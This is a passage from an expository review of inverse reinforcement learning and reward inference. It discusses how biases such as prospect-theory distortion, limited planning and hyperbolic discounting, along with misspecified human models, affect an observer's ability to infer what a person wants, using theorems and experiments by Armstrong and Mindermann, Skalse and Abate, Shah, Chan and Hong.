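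The case for a computational origin is stronger for probability weighting than for loss aversion. Loss aversion was weaker in mirrors than in lotteries in the main sample, and only about half as strong in mirrors as in lotteries among the better-paid students. An observer might therefore correct a person's overpayment for long shots but be more careful about overriding her refusal of a fair coin toss.

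Mirrors can also be used to measure part of each person's error. Banki and colleagues subtracted each participant's deviation in mirrors from her deviation in lotteries. If a woman values a 10 percent chance of 25 dollars at 4.50, she is two dollars above its expected value. If she values its mirror at 3.50, half of that excess appears without any risk and is a mistake. The other half may be a liking for risk or a further mistake, because people seem to reason less well about uncertain payments than about equivalent certain ones. Oprea reports that the remainder is generally small compared with the original deviation, while Data Colada finds that for error-free participants it still follows prospect theory. An observer using this method can safely remove the part of the distortion that also appears in mirrors, but still has to decide how to treat the rest.

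## When the same behaviour fits both explanations

Oprea's mirrors can measure people's errors because the experimenter knows what each set of boxes is worth. An observer of someone's ordinary life has to infer both what she wants and how she decides from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a complete record of her behaviour isn't enough to infer both.

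### Every policy has many explanations

They describe a person as a pair of a reward R and a planner p, their term for the human model. The pair is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise. This observer can already predict all her actions, and so would learn nothing new by watching her for longer.

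Every reward belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Three very simple pairs show how much the explanations can differ.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other | She always does what she wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other | She always does what she least wants |
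| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

The three pairs predict the same behaviour, but they would lead an assistant to act differently on her behalf. An assistant that believed she always does what she wants would copy her. One that believed she always does the opposite of what she wants would avoid everything she does. One that believed she wants nothing would have no reason to prefer any action over another.

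No cautious policy protects the assistant from this ignorance. Regret is the value a policy loses compared with the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that for every policy, there is a possible reward that makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

The result also affects methods that estimate an inference budget. A person who plans one step ahead takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If the reward is 1 for each action she actually takes and 0 for any other, a person who plans ten steps ahead will act the same way, because a different action would lose her a point and gain her nothing later. An observer who allows any reward function can therefore fit her behaviour with any planning depth, and learns nothing about how far ahead she plans. The latent inference budget model could recover search depths in mazes because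 Jacob and colleagues placed rewards only at the exits and assumed that all the agents shared them.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has four steps:

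1. Applying a compatible planner to its reward gives the policy. A program for the pair therefore needs only one short extra instruction to produce π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few lines of code turn π into any of the three pairs in the table. For example, the reward for always doing what she wants is "1 if π takes this action, 0 otherwise".
3. The three pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be. For each of them, K is at most K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair (p, R), where c is a small constant.
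4. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that treats a reward as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible, so is (−p, −R), and it takes only a short instruction to turn one into the other. The correct pair and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a one-character program produces the correct pair, and the argument would fail for that language. The argument works only in a language with short instructions for operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. Ordinary languages have them, although nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

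Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the three in the table. It would have to specify every bias exactly, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle like the one Tversky and Kahneman later gave to money managers, people disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

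These are reasonable grounds for the conjecture, but the case against using simplicity to choose between pairs doesn't depend on it. Even if the correct pair were as simple as the others, the observer would have no reason to prefer it to the pair with the opposite reward.

### Replies to the result

Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help. If we also count a program's running time, the pair whose planner ignores the reward still counts as simple, because that planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The other two pairs also stay simple if a planner may read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner, or only the reward, doesn't exclude all three pairs, because each contains one very simple part. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude all three, but an observer could then explain some situations with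 a planner that ignores a zero reward and others with a perfect planner and a fitted reward, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

A more serious objection is that people constantly infer what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can do this only because they share normative assumptions, such as beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A method cannot learn these assumptions from observed behaviour alone, so someone has to build them in.

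The observer might also look at how a person decides. In an example from the same paper, Alice plays poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, and she calls his bet. Either she wants the money and has worked out that she will probably win, or she wants Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The observer can tell these opposite rewards apart by checking whether she estimates the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they favour him.

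We can read Alice's wishes from her procedure only because its variables have names such as "probability of winning", and a brain has no such labels. The response times and eye movements that van Opheusden and colleagues checked give limited evidence about a player's procedure. They show something about how much she searches, but not what she wants.

The theorem shows that a method can't learn the reward and the human model together without assuming something about at least one of them. This matters much less for a method that considers only a few human models. For example, assuming noisy rationality with a positive coefficient rules out a person who always does what she least wants. The drawback is that the assumed models may all be wrong.

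### What stays hidden when the human model is right

Suppose the observer has somehow found the correct human model. Several rewards may still lead to the same behaviour, so the reward is only partially identifiable. For noisy rationality, the reason is visible in the formula. If a different reward lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount Φ(s), the change cancels:

$$\frac{e^{\theta (Q(s,a)-\Phi(s))}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta (Q(s,a')-\Phi(s))}} = \frac{e^{\theta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta Q(s,a')}}$$

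This is the potential shaping that Kim and colleagues had to remove from their method. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether such ambiguity matters for the observer's intended use of the reward. It is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same behaviour also give the same result in that use. They show that this holds for optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy planners as long as the observer uses the reward in the environment where the person acted, but it is not guaranteed in a new environment. For example, if a ferry always completes its crossing, a cyclist who takes it every day reveals nothing about how much she would mind if it turned back halfway, so a reward inferred from her choices could assign any value to that outcome.

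The problem is worse when people discount the future hyperbolically. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates such discounting with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the later benefits of exercise 30, and going home 0. A reward at delay t is divided by 1 + t. Before buying, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

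They distinguish three ways to handle the conflict. A resolute person keeps to her original plan, so she joins and exercises. A naive person, like Alice with the donuts, joins but then goes home. A sophisticated person, like Beth, never joins.

Suppose the observer knows that a woman is naive, that her rationality coefficient is 1, and exactly how she discounts. The observer still cannot tell whether she has the reward from the gym example or a quite different one, as the following calculation shows.

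| | Wants to be fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the later benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Probability that she buys | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probability that she exercises once she has bought | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Value of exercising after buying, with γ = 0.9 | 11 | −1 |

The last row uses ordinary discounting, which an assistant might adopt to correct for her inconsistency. With one reward the assistant should encourage her to exercise, and with the other it should leave her alone. The assistant can't tell from her behaviour in this setting which reward is right, however often she faces the choice.

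Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects all three kinds of planner with Boltzmann noise in any environment where episodes end after a limited number of steps and the person's actions affect where she ends up. Whatever her true reward, another reward would lead to the same behaviour but have different optimal policies under ordinary discounting. The only exception is when she discounts the first step of delay exactly as ordinary discounting does.

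They also treat limited planning as a form of discounting, in which rewards have a weight of one up to the horizon and zero beyond it. A second theorem covers differences at later delays, so it applies to many such planners, but it guarantees only that the problem occurs in at least one environment. So even if we know exactly where a person stops planning, we can't always work out what she would choose if she planned further.

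These theorems treat all mathematically possible rewards alike. An observer may reasonably think it unlikely that someone enjoys paying for a gym she doesn't want to use, and can express this in a prior. Observing the woman's choices in other environments can also help distinguish the explanations. Offered the benefits of exercise without the effort, she would be keen to accept if she wanted to be fit, but indifferent if she only liked having a membership. Skalse and Abate suggest extending the analysis to prospect theory.

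### Four explanations of one refusal

We can compare distorted evaluation with unfinished planning by fixing the reward and considering only a few human models. Suppose a woman's reward is the money she receives. She can take a guaranteed 100 dollars one step away, or move towards a gamble with an 80 percent chance of 130 dollars, where the outcomes are two steps away. She takes the 100 dollars.

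She may look one or two steps ahead, and she may be risk-neutral or follow cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with the median parameters. This gives four possible agents, which the observer initially considers equally likely. Each agent assigns zero value to outcomes beyond the steps she looks ahead and takes her preferred action with probability 0.9.

With a budget of one, both agents compare 100 dollars with nothing and refuse the gamble. With a budget of two, the CPT agent sees the gamble but values it at 44.0, compared with 57.5 for the certain money, so she refuses too. Only the risk-neutral agent with a budget of two favours the gamble, which is worth 104 dollars to her. After a refusal, the other three agents are tied at 0.32 each.

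The ambiguity matters when an assistant could tell her what lies two steps away. If she is risk-neutral and looks only one step ahead, she will be glad to hear about the gamble. If she follows CPT and has already seen the gamble, the information is useless to her.

The observer can tell the agents apart with two more choices. In the first, the 130 dollars are certain but still two steps away, and she takes them. In the second, the original gamble is only one step away, and she refuses it.

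| Agent | Refuses the distant gamble | Accepts a distant, certain 130 | Refuses the near gamble | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 1, risk-neutral | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Budget 1, CPT | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| Budget 2, risk-neutral | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Budget 2, CPT | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.88 |

She accepts the certain 130 dollars, which shows that she can see two steps ahead, so a short horizon is now an unlikely reason for the first refusal. Her refusal of the near gamble shows that she dislikes it, since she can hardly have overlooked it. If she had instead missed the certain 130 dollars and taken the near gamble, the observer would assign a probability of 0.88 to the risk-neutral agent with a budget of one.

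The observer should vary the odds and the search separately, keeping one fixed while changing the other. If the observer changes both at once by offering a guaranteed 130 dollars one step away, all four agents favour it, so the choice does not distinguish between them.

Both choices are necessary. Suppose we add a fifth agent, who is risk-neutral and sees everything but discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Relative to the certain 100 dollars, the distant gamble is worth only 93.6 dollars to her, and the distant, certain 130 dollars is worth 117. She therefore refuses the distant gamble and accepts the certain 130 dollars, as the CPT agent with a budget of two does. Only the near gamble distinguishes them, because the impatient agent would take it and the CPT agent would not. With her included, the probability of the CPT agent with a budget of two is still 0.80.

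Some other explanations also fit all three choices. An agent with a budget of two, exact probabilities and a reward equal to money raised to the power 0.8 makes the same choices as the CPT agent, because the distortion and the reward affect behaviour only in combination. To tell these agents apart, the observer would need choices at other odds, such as the one between a 25 percent chance of 100 dollars and a 20 percent chance of 130. Search can also be limited in ways other than depth. If people misjudge gambles because they imagine too few outcomes, even a gamble one step away can be too hard to value, so the observer should repeat the choice and allow more time to think.

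Finally, the numbers depend on the observer considering only a few possible agents and knowing the reward. If the observer allowed any reward, the hypothesis that the woman always does what she wants would explain all three choices perfectly.

### Learning the human model from known rewards

An observer can learn a model of human behaviour instead of listing candidate models. It watches people in tasks where their rewards are known, learns how they turn rewards into actions, and uses the result to infer their rewards in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties.

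They represented the human model by a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure resembles a standard planning algorithm. Given a map and a reward, it produces a policy. Their main algorithm works in two stages:

1. It trains the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards until the network reproduces the agents' choices.
2. It freezes the network and adjusts a guess at the reward for each of 1,000 further policies until the network's output matches the policy.

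A second algorithm works without known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together to fit 8,000 policies. The first step builds in the assumption that people are close to optimal.

The researchers tried 12 kinds of agent. Six chose the best action according to their own, possibly biased, values: an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner, one agent that overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, and one that underestimated it. The other six had the same values but chose with Boltzmann noise. The researchers scored each method by planning optimally with the reward it inferred and measuring the true reward earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows results for the agents closest to the two explanations compared here, and the average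 over all 12.

| Agent | Network assumes optimal agent | Network assumes Boltzmann agent | Learned with known rewards | Learned without known rewards | Exact near-optimal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Myopic, noisy | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
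| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the human model did better than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. For the optimal agent, the exact planner scored 98.1 percent and the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9. The exact planner also scored higher for the other five agents without noise, but its average was much lower because it did badly with most of the noisy agents. An exact planner that allowed for noise would have been a fairer comparison.

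The scores also make every method look better than it is, because an assistant can do well knowing only the location of the best square. An observer with the wrong human model can still learn that location from an agent that eventually goes there.

The second algorithm's dependence on its starting point illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result. When Shah and colleagues left out the training on optimal agents, the average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6 percent, even though the network predicted the agents' actions on new maps more accurately than before. Without an assumption that the agents were roughly rational, nothing constrained the inferred rewards to match what the agents wanted.

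### From behaviour straight to reward

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do without a human model altogether. They train a neural network on recordings of behaviour and the rewards behind them, so that it can predict a reward directly from new recordings. One part of the network, f, condenses a set of recordings T into a summary. Another part, g, uses the summary to predict the reward of any state S. Training minimises the average squared error:

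$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\big(g(S, f(T)) - R(S)\big)^2\right]$$

The prediction with the smallest squared error is the probability-weighted average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method approaches this average as the training data grow, if the network is flexible enough and training finds the best fit. They also prove that an assistant that maximises the average reward does as well as possible given the information in the behaviour.

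This doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose half the gym members in the training data want to be fit and the other half only like having a membership, with the rewards in the earlier table. Both groups behave identically, so the method predicts the same rewards for both: −8.5 for exercising and 15 for the later benefits. With γ = 0.9, exercise then has a value of 5, and the assistant encourages everyone to exercise. This is the wrong policy for the members who only like having a membership, but it is the best single policy because it loses only 1 for each of them and gains 11 for each member who wants to be fit.

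The experiments used a simulated robot arm. Most involved 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In one experiment, the recordings showed the arm reaching towards an object's goal position without picking the object up. An arm trained on the inferred reward moved the object 82 percent of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90 percent for an arm trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the recordings made no progress.

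Results on difficult tasks were much worse with less training data. When the recordings showed the arm circling the wrong place, the score for moving an object was 0.78 with the full training set but 0.02 with 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. The score for simply reaching a goal fell from 0.93 to 0.50. Most failures occurred where the labelled states left gaps, because the arm then moved to places where the network wrongly predicted a high reward.

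A version of the method adapted to Shah and colleagues' grids scored close to the maximum for all 12 kinds of agent and never did worse than the algorithm trained on known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it did well because it avoids the difficulty of learning a planner and then inverting it. The result weakens the conclusion that the drawbacks of learning from data outweigh the benefits, at least when known rewards are plentiful.

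### Whether people behave alike in both sets of tasks

Both approaches assume that behaviour relates to reward in the same way in the training tasks as in the tasks where the observer needs the answer. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Both papers use simulated behaviour from the same kinds of agent for training and testing, so neither tests the assumption on people.

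People may not decide the same way in every task. Peterson and colleagues found that the way people distort their evaluations seems to vary with the choice they face, and Kim and colleagues found the same for planning depth. The most convenient tasks with known rewards are games played for points, and a person may think about a game quite differently from a medical decision.

Treating the rewards as known is also an assumption about the person. A player who is assumed to want points may want to finish quickly or to impress the experimenter, and her choices alone cannot rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann consider normative assumptions of this kind unavoidable. This one is easier to defend than most, because the observer can choose simple tasks and pay people for their points.

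The example of the four agents suggests that the observer should vary both the odds and the depth in the tasks where the rewards are known. If every training gamble is one step away, the risk-neutral agents with budgets of one and two behave identically, and the observer learns nothing about their planning. When the agent with the smaller budget later passes up a guaranteed 130 dollars two steps away, a model trained on those gambles may treat her oversight as a preference.

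## What a wrong model of the person does to the inferred reward

An observer who mistakes an oversight for a preference may be slightly wrong about what a person wants, or may conclude that they want the opposite. The error is hard to measure on real people because nobody has an independent record of their rewards. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people with known rewards and biases and checked how well an observer could recover the rewards.

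### One change to the Bellman equation at a time

A perfect planner can find the value V(s) of every state by repeating the Bellman update until the values stop changing:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

For each action, the planner adds the next reward to the discounted value of the state that follows, averages over what might happen, and keeps the best result. Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person one bias by changing one part of this formula. For prospect-type rewards, they replaced r by f(r):

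$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \log(1+r) & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ -c\,\log(1+|r|) & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

where c sets the strength of loss aversion. For short foresight, they left the formula alone but stopped after h rounds, so the person takes account of h steps and ignores everything later. Another version of short-sightedness lowers γ. The remaining biases included Boltzmann noise, hyperbolic discounting, optimism, and mistaken ideas about how much control a person has over events.

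The prospect version is only a rough substitute for cumulative prospect theory (CPT), because it has no probability weighting. It predicts that a person will take a certain 20 points over a 20 percent chance of 105, because the certain points count as 3.04 and the gamble as 0.2 × 4.66 = 0.93. CPT with the median parameters predicts that the person will take the gamble. The logarithm is also far more curved than Tversky and Kahneman's value function. Because the logarithm applies at every step, two rewards of 50 count 70 percent more than one reward of 100.

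### Biased behaviour can reveal more

The main experiment used 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each at one of four levels, which gave 64 candidate rewards. The observer knew the person's bias exactly, saw 3, 15 or 30 moves at a time, and computed the exact posterior. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. An observer that ignores the data and keeps a uniform prior has a loss of log 64, or 4.16.

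With enough data, every bias except the prospect one had at least one setting at which the observer learned more than it did from a perfect planner. The researchers had expected perfect planners to be the easiest to learn from. The observer learned most from optimism, followed by a tendency to treat all the possible results of an action as almost equally likely, and then Boltzmann noise. The comparison favours the biases somewhat, because it uses the best setting of each one and a perfect planner has no settings. Many other settings made inference worse.

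Chan and colleagues explain the result by mutual information:

$$I(\theta; d(\theta)) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$$

Here θ is the reward, d(θ) is the policy it leads to, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the most anyone could learn about the reward from the policy. A perfect planner's policy shows only which actions are best, so rewards with the same best actions cannot be told apart.

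In the simplest example, one option is worth a positive whole number and the other is worth nothing. A perfect planner always takes the first option, whatever its value, so the planner's choices reveal nothing about that value. If the value is 1, 2, 3 or 4, a noisy planner with a rationality coefficient of 1 takes the first option with probability 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 or 0.98 respectively, so unlimited choices would reveal the value exactly. But if the value is 3, an observer needs about 175 choices on average before 3 becomes twenty times as probable as 4. The observer also has to know the coefficient, because choices alone can't distinguish a higher coefficient from a larger reward.

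The prospect bias was probably the exception because of its form. Someone with this bias acts exactly as a perfect planner with rewards f(r) would, so her choices are just as uniform as the planner's. The logarithm also moves the candidate rewards closer together, turning 1 and 4 into 0.69 and 1.61.

Short foresight, by contrast, changes which outcomes affect a person's choice. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a five-by-five grid containing a hole and two reward squares, one worth 4 and the other worth either 1 or nothing. A perfect planner walks round the hole to the 4 in both cases. A person who looks five steps ahead goes to the other square if it is worth 1, so an observer can infer that square's value from her route.

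### A driver who looks three steps ahead

The driving task shows the same effect in a more realistic setting. A simulated driver wants to merge between two slower cars in the right lane while keeping up her speed. The observer knows how far ahead she plans and considers four possible weights on speed. Each planning step lasts a tenth of a second.

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Information gained | Similarity of inferred and true reward weights |
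|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

With four equally likely weights, an observer who learns nothing has a loss of 1.386. The driver who looks seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever her weight on speed, so the observer learns almost nothing. With a shorter horizon, a driver who cares enough about speed leaves the road to overtake the car in front. The losses in the first two rows are almost exactly what the observer would have if it could separate the four weights into two pairs (0.693) or tell one weight from the other three (0.824). So with a short horizon, the observer can tell whether speed matters a lot to the driver, but not exactly how much.

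The last column comes from a different method, which returns a single estimate of the reward. Chan and colleagues started its search from the true weights, which made the test easy. They also suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. The driving example shows the drawback of doing so, because the more informative driver leaves the road.

### Worse than learning nothing

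All these results depend on the observer knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues made the observer assume Boltzmann noise instead, its losses rose by far more than they had differed between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the data and keep its prior.

For example, suppose the woman in the maze prefers exit B to exit A, but B lies beyond the two steps she plans, and she leaves by A five times. An observer who assumes that she sees both exits and picks the one she prefers with probability 0.9 lowers the probability that she prefers B from 0.5 to 0.00002. The observer's log loss rises from 0.69 to 11. If she had preferred A, the loss would have been close to zero, so the average over the two cases is 5.5, about eight times the loss from ignoring the data.

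An observer who knows her horizon realises that she would have chosen A in either case, so it stays at 0.5. Each further exit through A makes the mistaken observer more certain of the wrong answer, so more data does not help.

An inexact model of the person can still avoid this. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true of an observer who confused the two forms of short-sightedness, mistaking a short planning horizon for a low discount factor or the reverse. A rough idea of how far ahead someone plans can therefore be much better than assuming unlimited foresight. Chan and colleagues add that an observer still needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

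### When small errors stay small

No human model will be perfect, so it matters whether a more accurate model reliably leads to a more accurate inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's true action probabilities and the assumed ones, and error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

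Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, any finite record of decisions could come from a person who is as close as we like to the assumed model in every state, yet whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters can be more than half its largest possible value. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter near 0 favours low numbers, and one near 1 favours high numbers. She picks 1, so the observer infers a parameter near 1. Her true parameter is near 0, but she greatly overvalues an interval around 1 that is so narrow that the bias hardly changes her overall behaviour.

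Such a person would have to be biased at exactly the actions in the record, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely. Their second theorem excludes cases like this and gives an upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the expected error in the reward, and the right side is the average error in the human model over the states the person visits. Halving the model error halves the limit on the reward error. The constant c measures how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves as the reward changes, and is unrelated to loss aversion here.

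The theorem requires this curve to have a single peak. Once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up from the centre is best if the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

For a short-sighted person, they also limit the model error itself. If the observer assumes a discount factor γ̃ and the true one is γ*, the divergence is at most

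$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, the limit is 1,200. By comparison, the divergence between choosing the better of two options 73 percent of the time and choosing at random is only 0.11. The formula guarantees that the error disappears as the two discount factors converge, but it is no practical help when they are this far apart.

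Simulations by Hong and colleagues gave more encouraging results. They used gridworlds with a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping place worth 1. As the simulated person became more short-sighted, or more overconfident about controlling her movements, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally to the error in the model.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and treated its play as the true human behaviour. The observer then had to infer the pad's position using a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the network's play in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the network's share grew.

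In this test, every change to the observer's model brings it closer to how the person decides, which is harder to achieve in practice. A researcher who adds loss aversion to a model of someone who is actually short-sighted may fit that person's choices better without getting any closer to how they decide.

### Mistakes that only change the scale

Squared distance is also a questionable measure of error. If we multiply all rewards by ten, the squared distance can be huge although the best behaviour stays the same. Conversely, rewards of 0.1 and −0.1 are close together but favour opposite actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask whether an observer with unlimited data would infer the right best policies, or the right ranking of all policies. They find that the answer depends on the assumed model:

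- An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if the assumption is wrong in any way.
- An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice still gets the best policies right for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.
- The same observer gets the whole ranking right only if the person does follow the Boltzmann formula. Her rationality coefficient can have any value.

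The second result shows that inference assuming noisy rationality still finds the best policy when a bias only makes mistakes more frequent, but not when it makes a wrong action the most frequent one. This holds for both distorted evaluation and unfinished planning. The short-sighted woman in the maze makes the wrong choice most often, and so does anyone who usually takes 100 dollars over an 80 percent chance of 130 although their true reward is proportional to money.

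The third result confirms that a wrong coefficient only rescales the reward and leaves its order unchanged.

### No tolerance for a wrong discount factor

Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward roughly unrelated to the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0 they rank all policies the same way, at 1 they rank them in reverse, and at 0.5 they are roughly unrelated. Most pairs of rewards are close to 0.5. For the standard human models, any error in the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. An error in the transition probabilities has the same effect.

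A small example shows why. They give its structure, and the numbers here are illustrative. A traveller can go straight to her destination or stop at one place on the way.

| | Ann | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going straight there | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for reaching the stop | 0 | 90 |
| Reward for continuing from the stop | 2 | −98 |
| Value of the route with the stop, γ = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Value of the route with the stop, γ = 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.82 |

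If both women discount by 0.9, they behave identically, so an observer who assumes 0.91 infers the same reward for both. But at 0.91 the stop is worth making for Ann and not for Bea, so the inferred reward must be wrong about one of them. The two women's rewards differ by potential shaping, and this difference is harmless here only if the observer uses the right discount factor.

Their example for transition probabilities is a person on a slippery floor. When she tries to go right, she moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. One possible reward gives her 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so she has the same reason to go right on the slippery floor under either reward. On a firm floor, she would go right under the first reward and avoid it under the second.

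These are worst cases. Few people have a reward of 90 for one step and −98 for the next, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the problem may disappear if the observer can rule out such rewards. For example, if only one step carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does not affect which policy is best. Chan and colleagues found that an approximately correct model worked well, probably because they averaged over a few candidate rewards on a few states, whereas the theorems cover every possible reward.

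Skalse and Abate also show that no human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward is robust to even small errors in the observed behaviour. At a coefficient of 1, someone who slightly likes an option, at 0.1, chooses it over nothing 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent for someone who slightly dislikes it, at −0.1, so a small error in the recorded choices can reverse the inferred preference. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not solve the problem, because a large reward can still include differences that hardly affect behaviour.

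### What follows for depth and distortion

The discount theorem does not directly cover a planner with a fixed horizon, because it applies to models in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, and shaping can change behaviour when the horizon is short. But there is little reason to expect a wrong horizon to distort the inferred reward less than a wrong discount factor does. Adding a step to the horizon changes the weight of one reward from zero to one, while changing γ from 0.9 to 0.91 slightly changes the weight of every later reward.

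A lemma in the earlier paper by Skalse and Abate shows that a wrong human model is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for some other reward that ranks policies the same way as the true one. Suppose a woman follows the Boltzmann formula but acts on f(r) instead of her true reward r. An observer who does not know about the distortion infers f(r), which is harmless if f(r) and r rank policies the same way.

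If a person distorts rewards and the observer's model ignores this, the inferred reward still ranks outcomes correctly when only one size of reward is at stake. If she gets 10 for arriving home and nothing otherwise, the distortion turns 10 into some other positive number, which only changes the scale. With several sizes, the ranking can change. Two stops worth 50 each are worth less in total than one stop worth 105. If she applies the median value function at every step, the two stops count as 62.5 and the single one as 60.1, so the observer wrongly infers that the two stops are worth more.

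Probability weighting is harder to absorb in this way. Someone who treats a 1% chance as a 10% chance behaves much as if she had the wrong transition probabilities, and the theorems' guarantees don't apply in that case.

### How carefully the person chooses

The tolerance for a wrong rationality coefficient holds only with unlimited data. Often an observer has only a few observed choices and a fixed list of candidate rewards. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied how much the coefficient matters under these conditions in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023). They compared three kinds of feedback: demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two finished routes, and emergency stops, where the person decides when a robot should halt.

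In simulated gridworlds, one observer assumed a coefficient of 1 for everyone, while another first estimated the coefficient from feedback on four tasks with known rewards. When people chose very carelessly, estimating the coefficient gave much better results than assuming it was 1, and nearly as good as using the true value.

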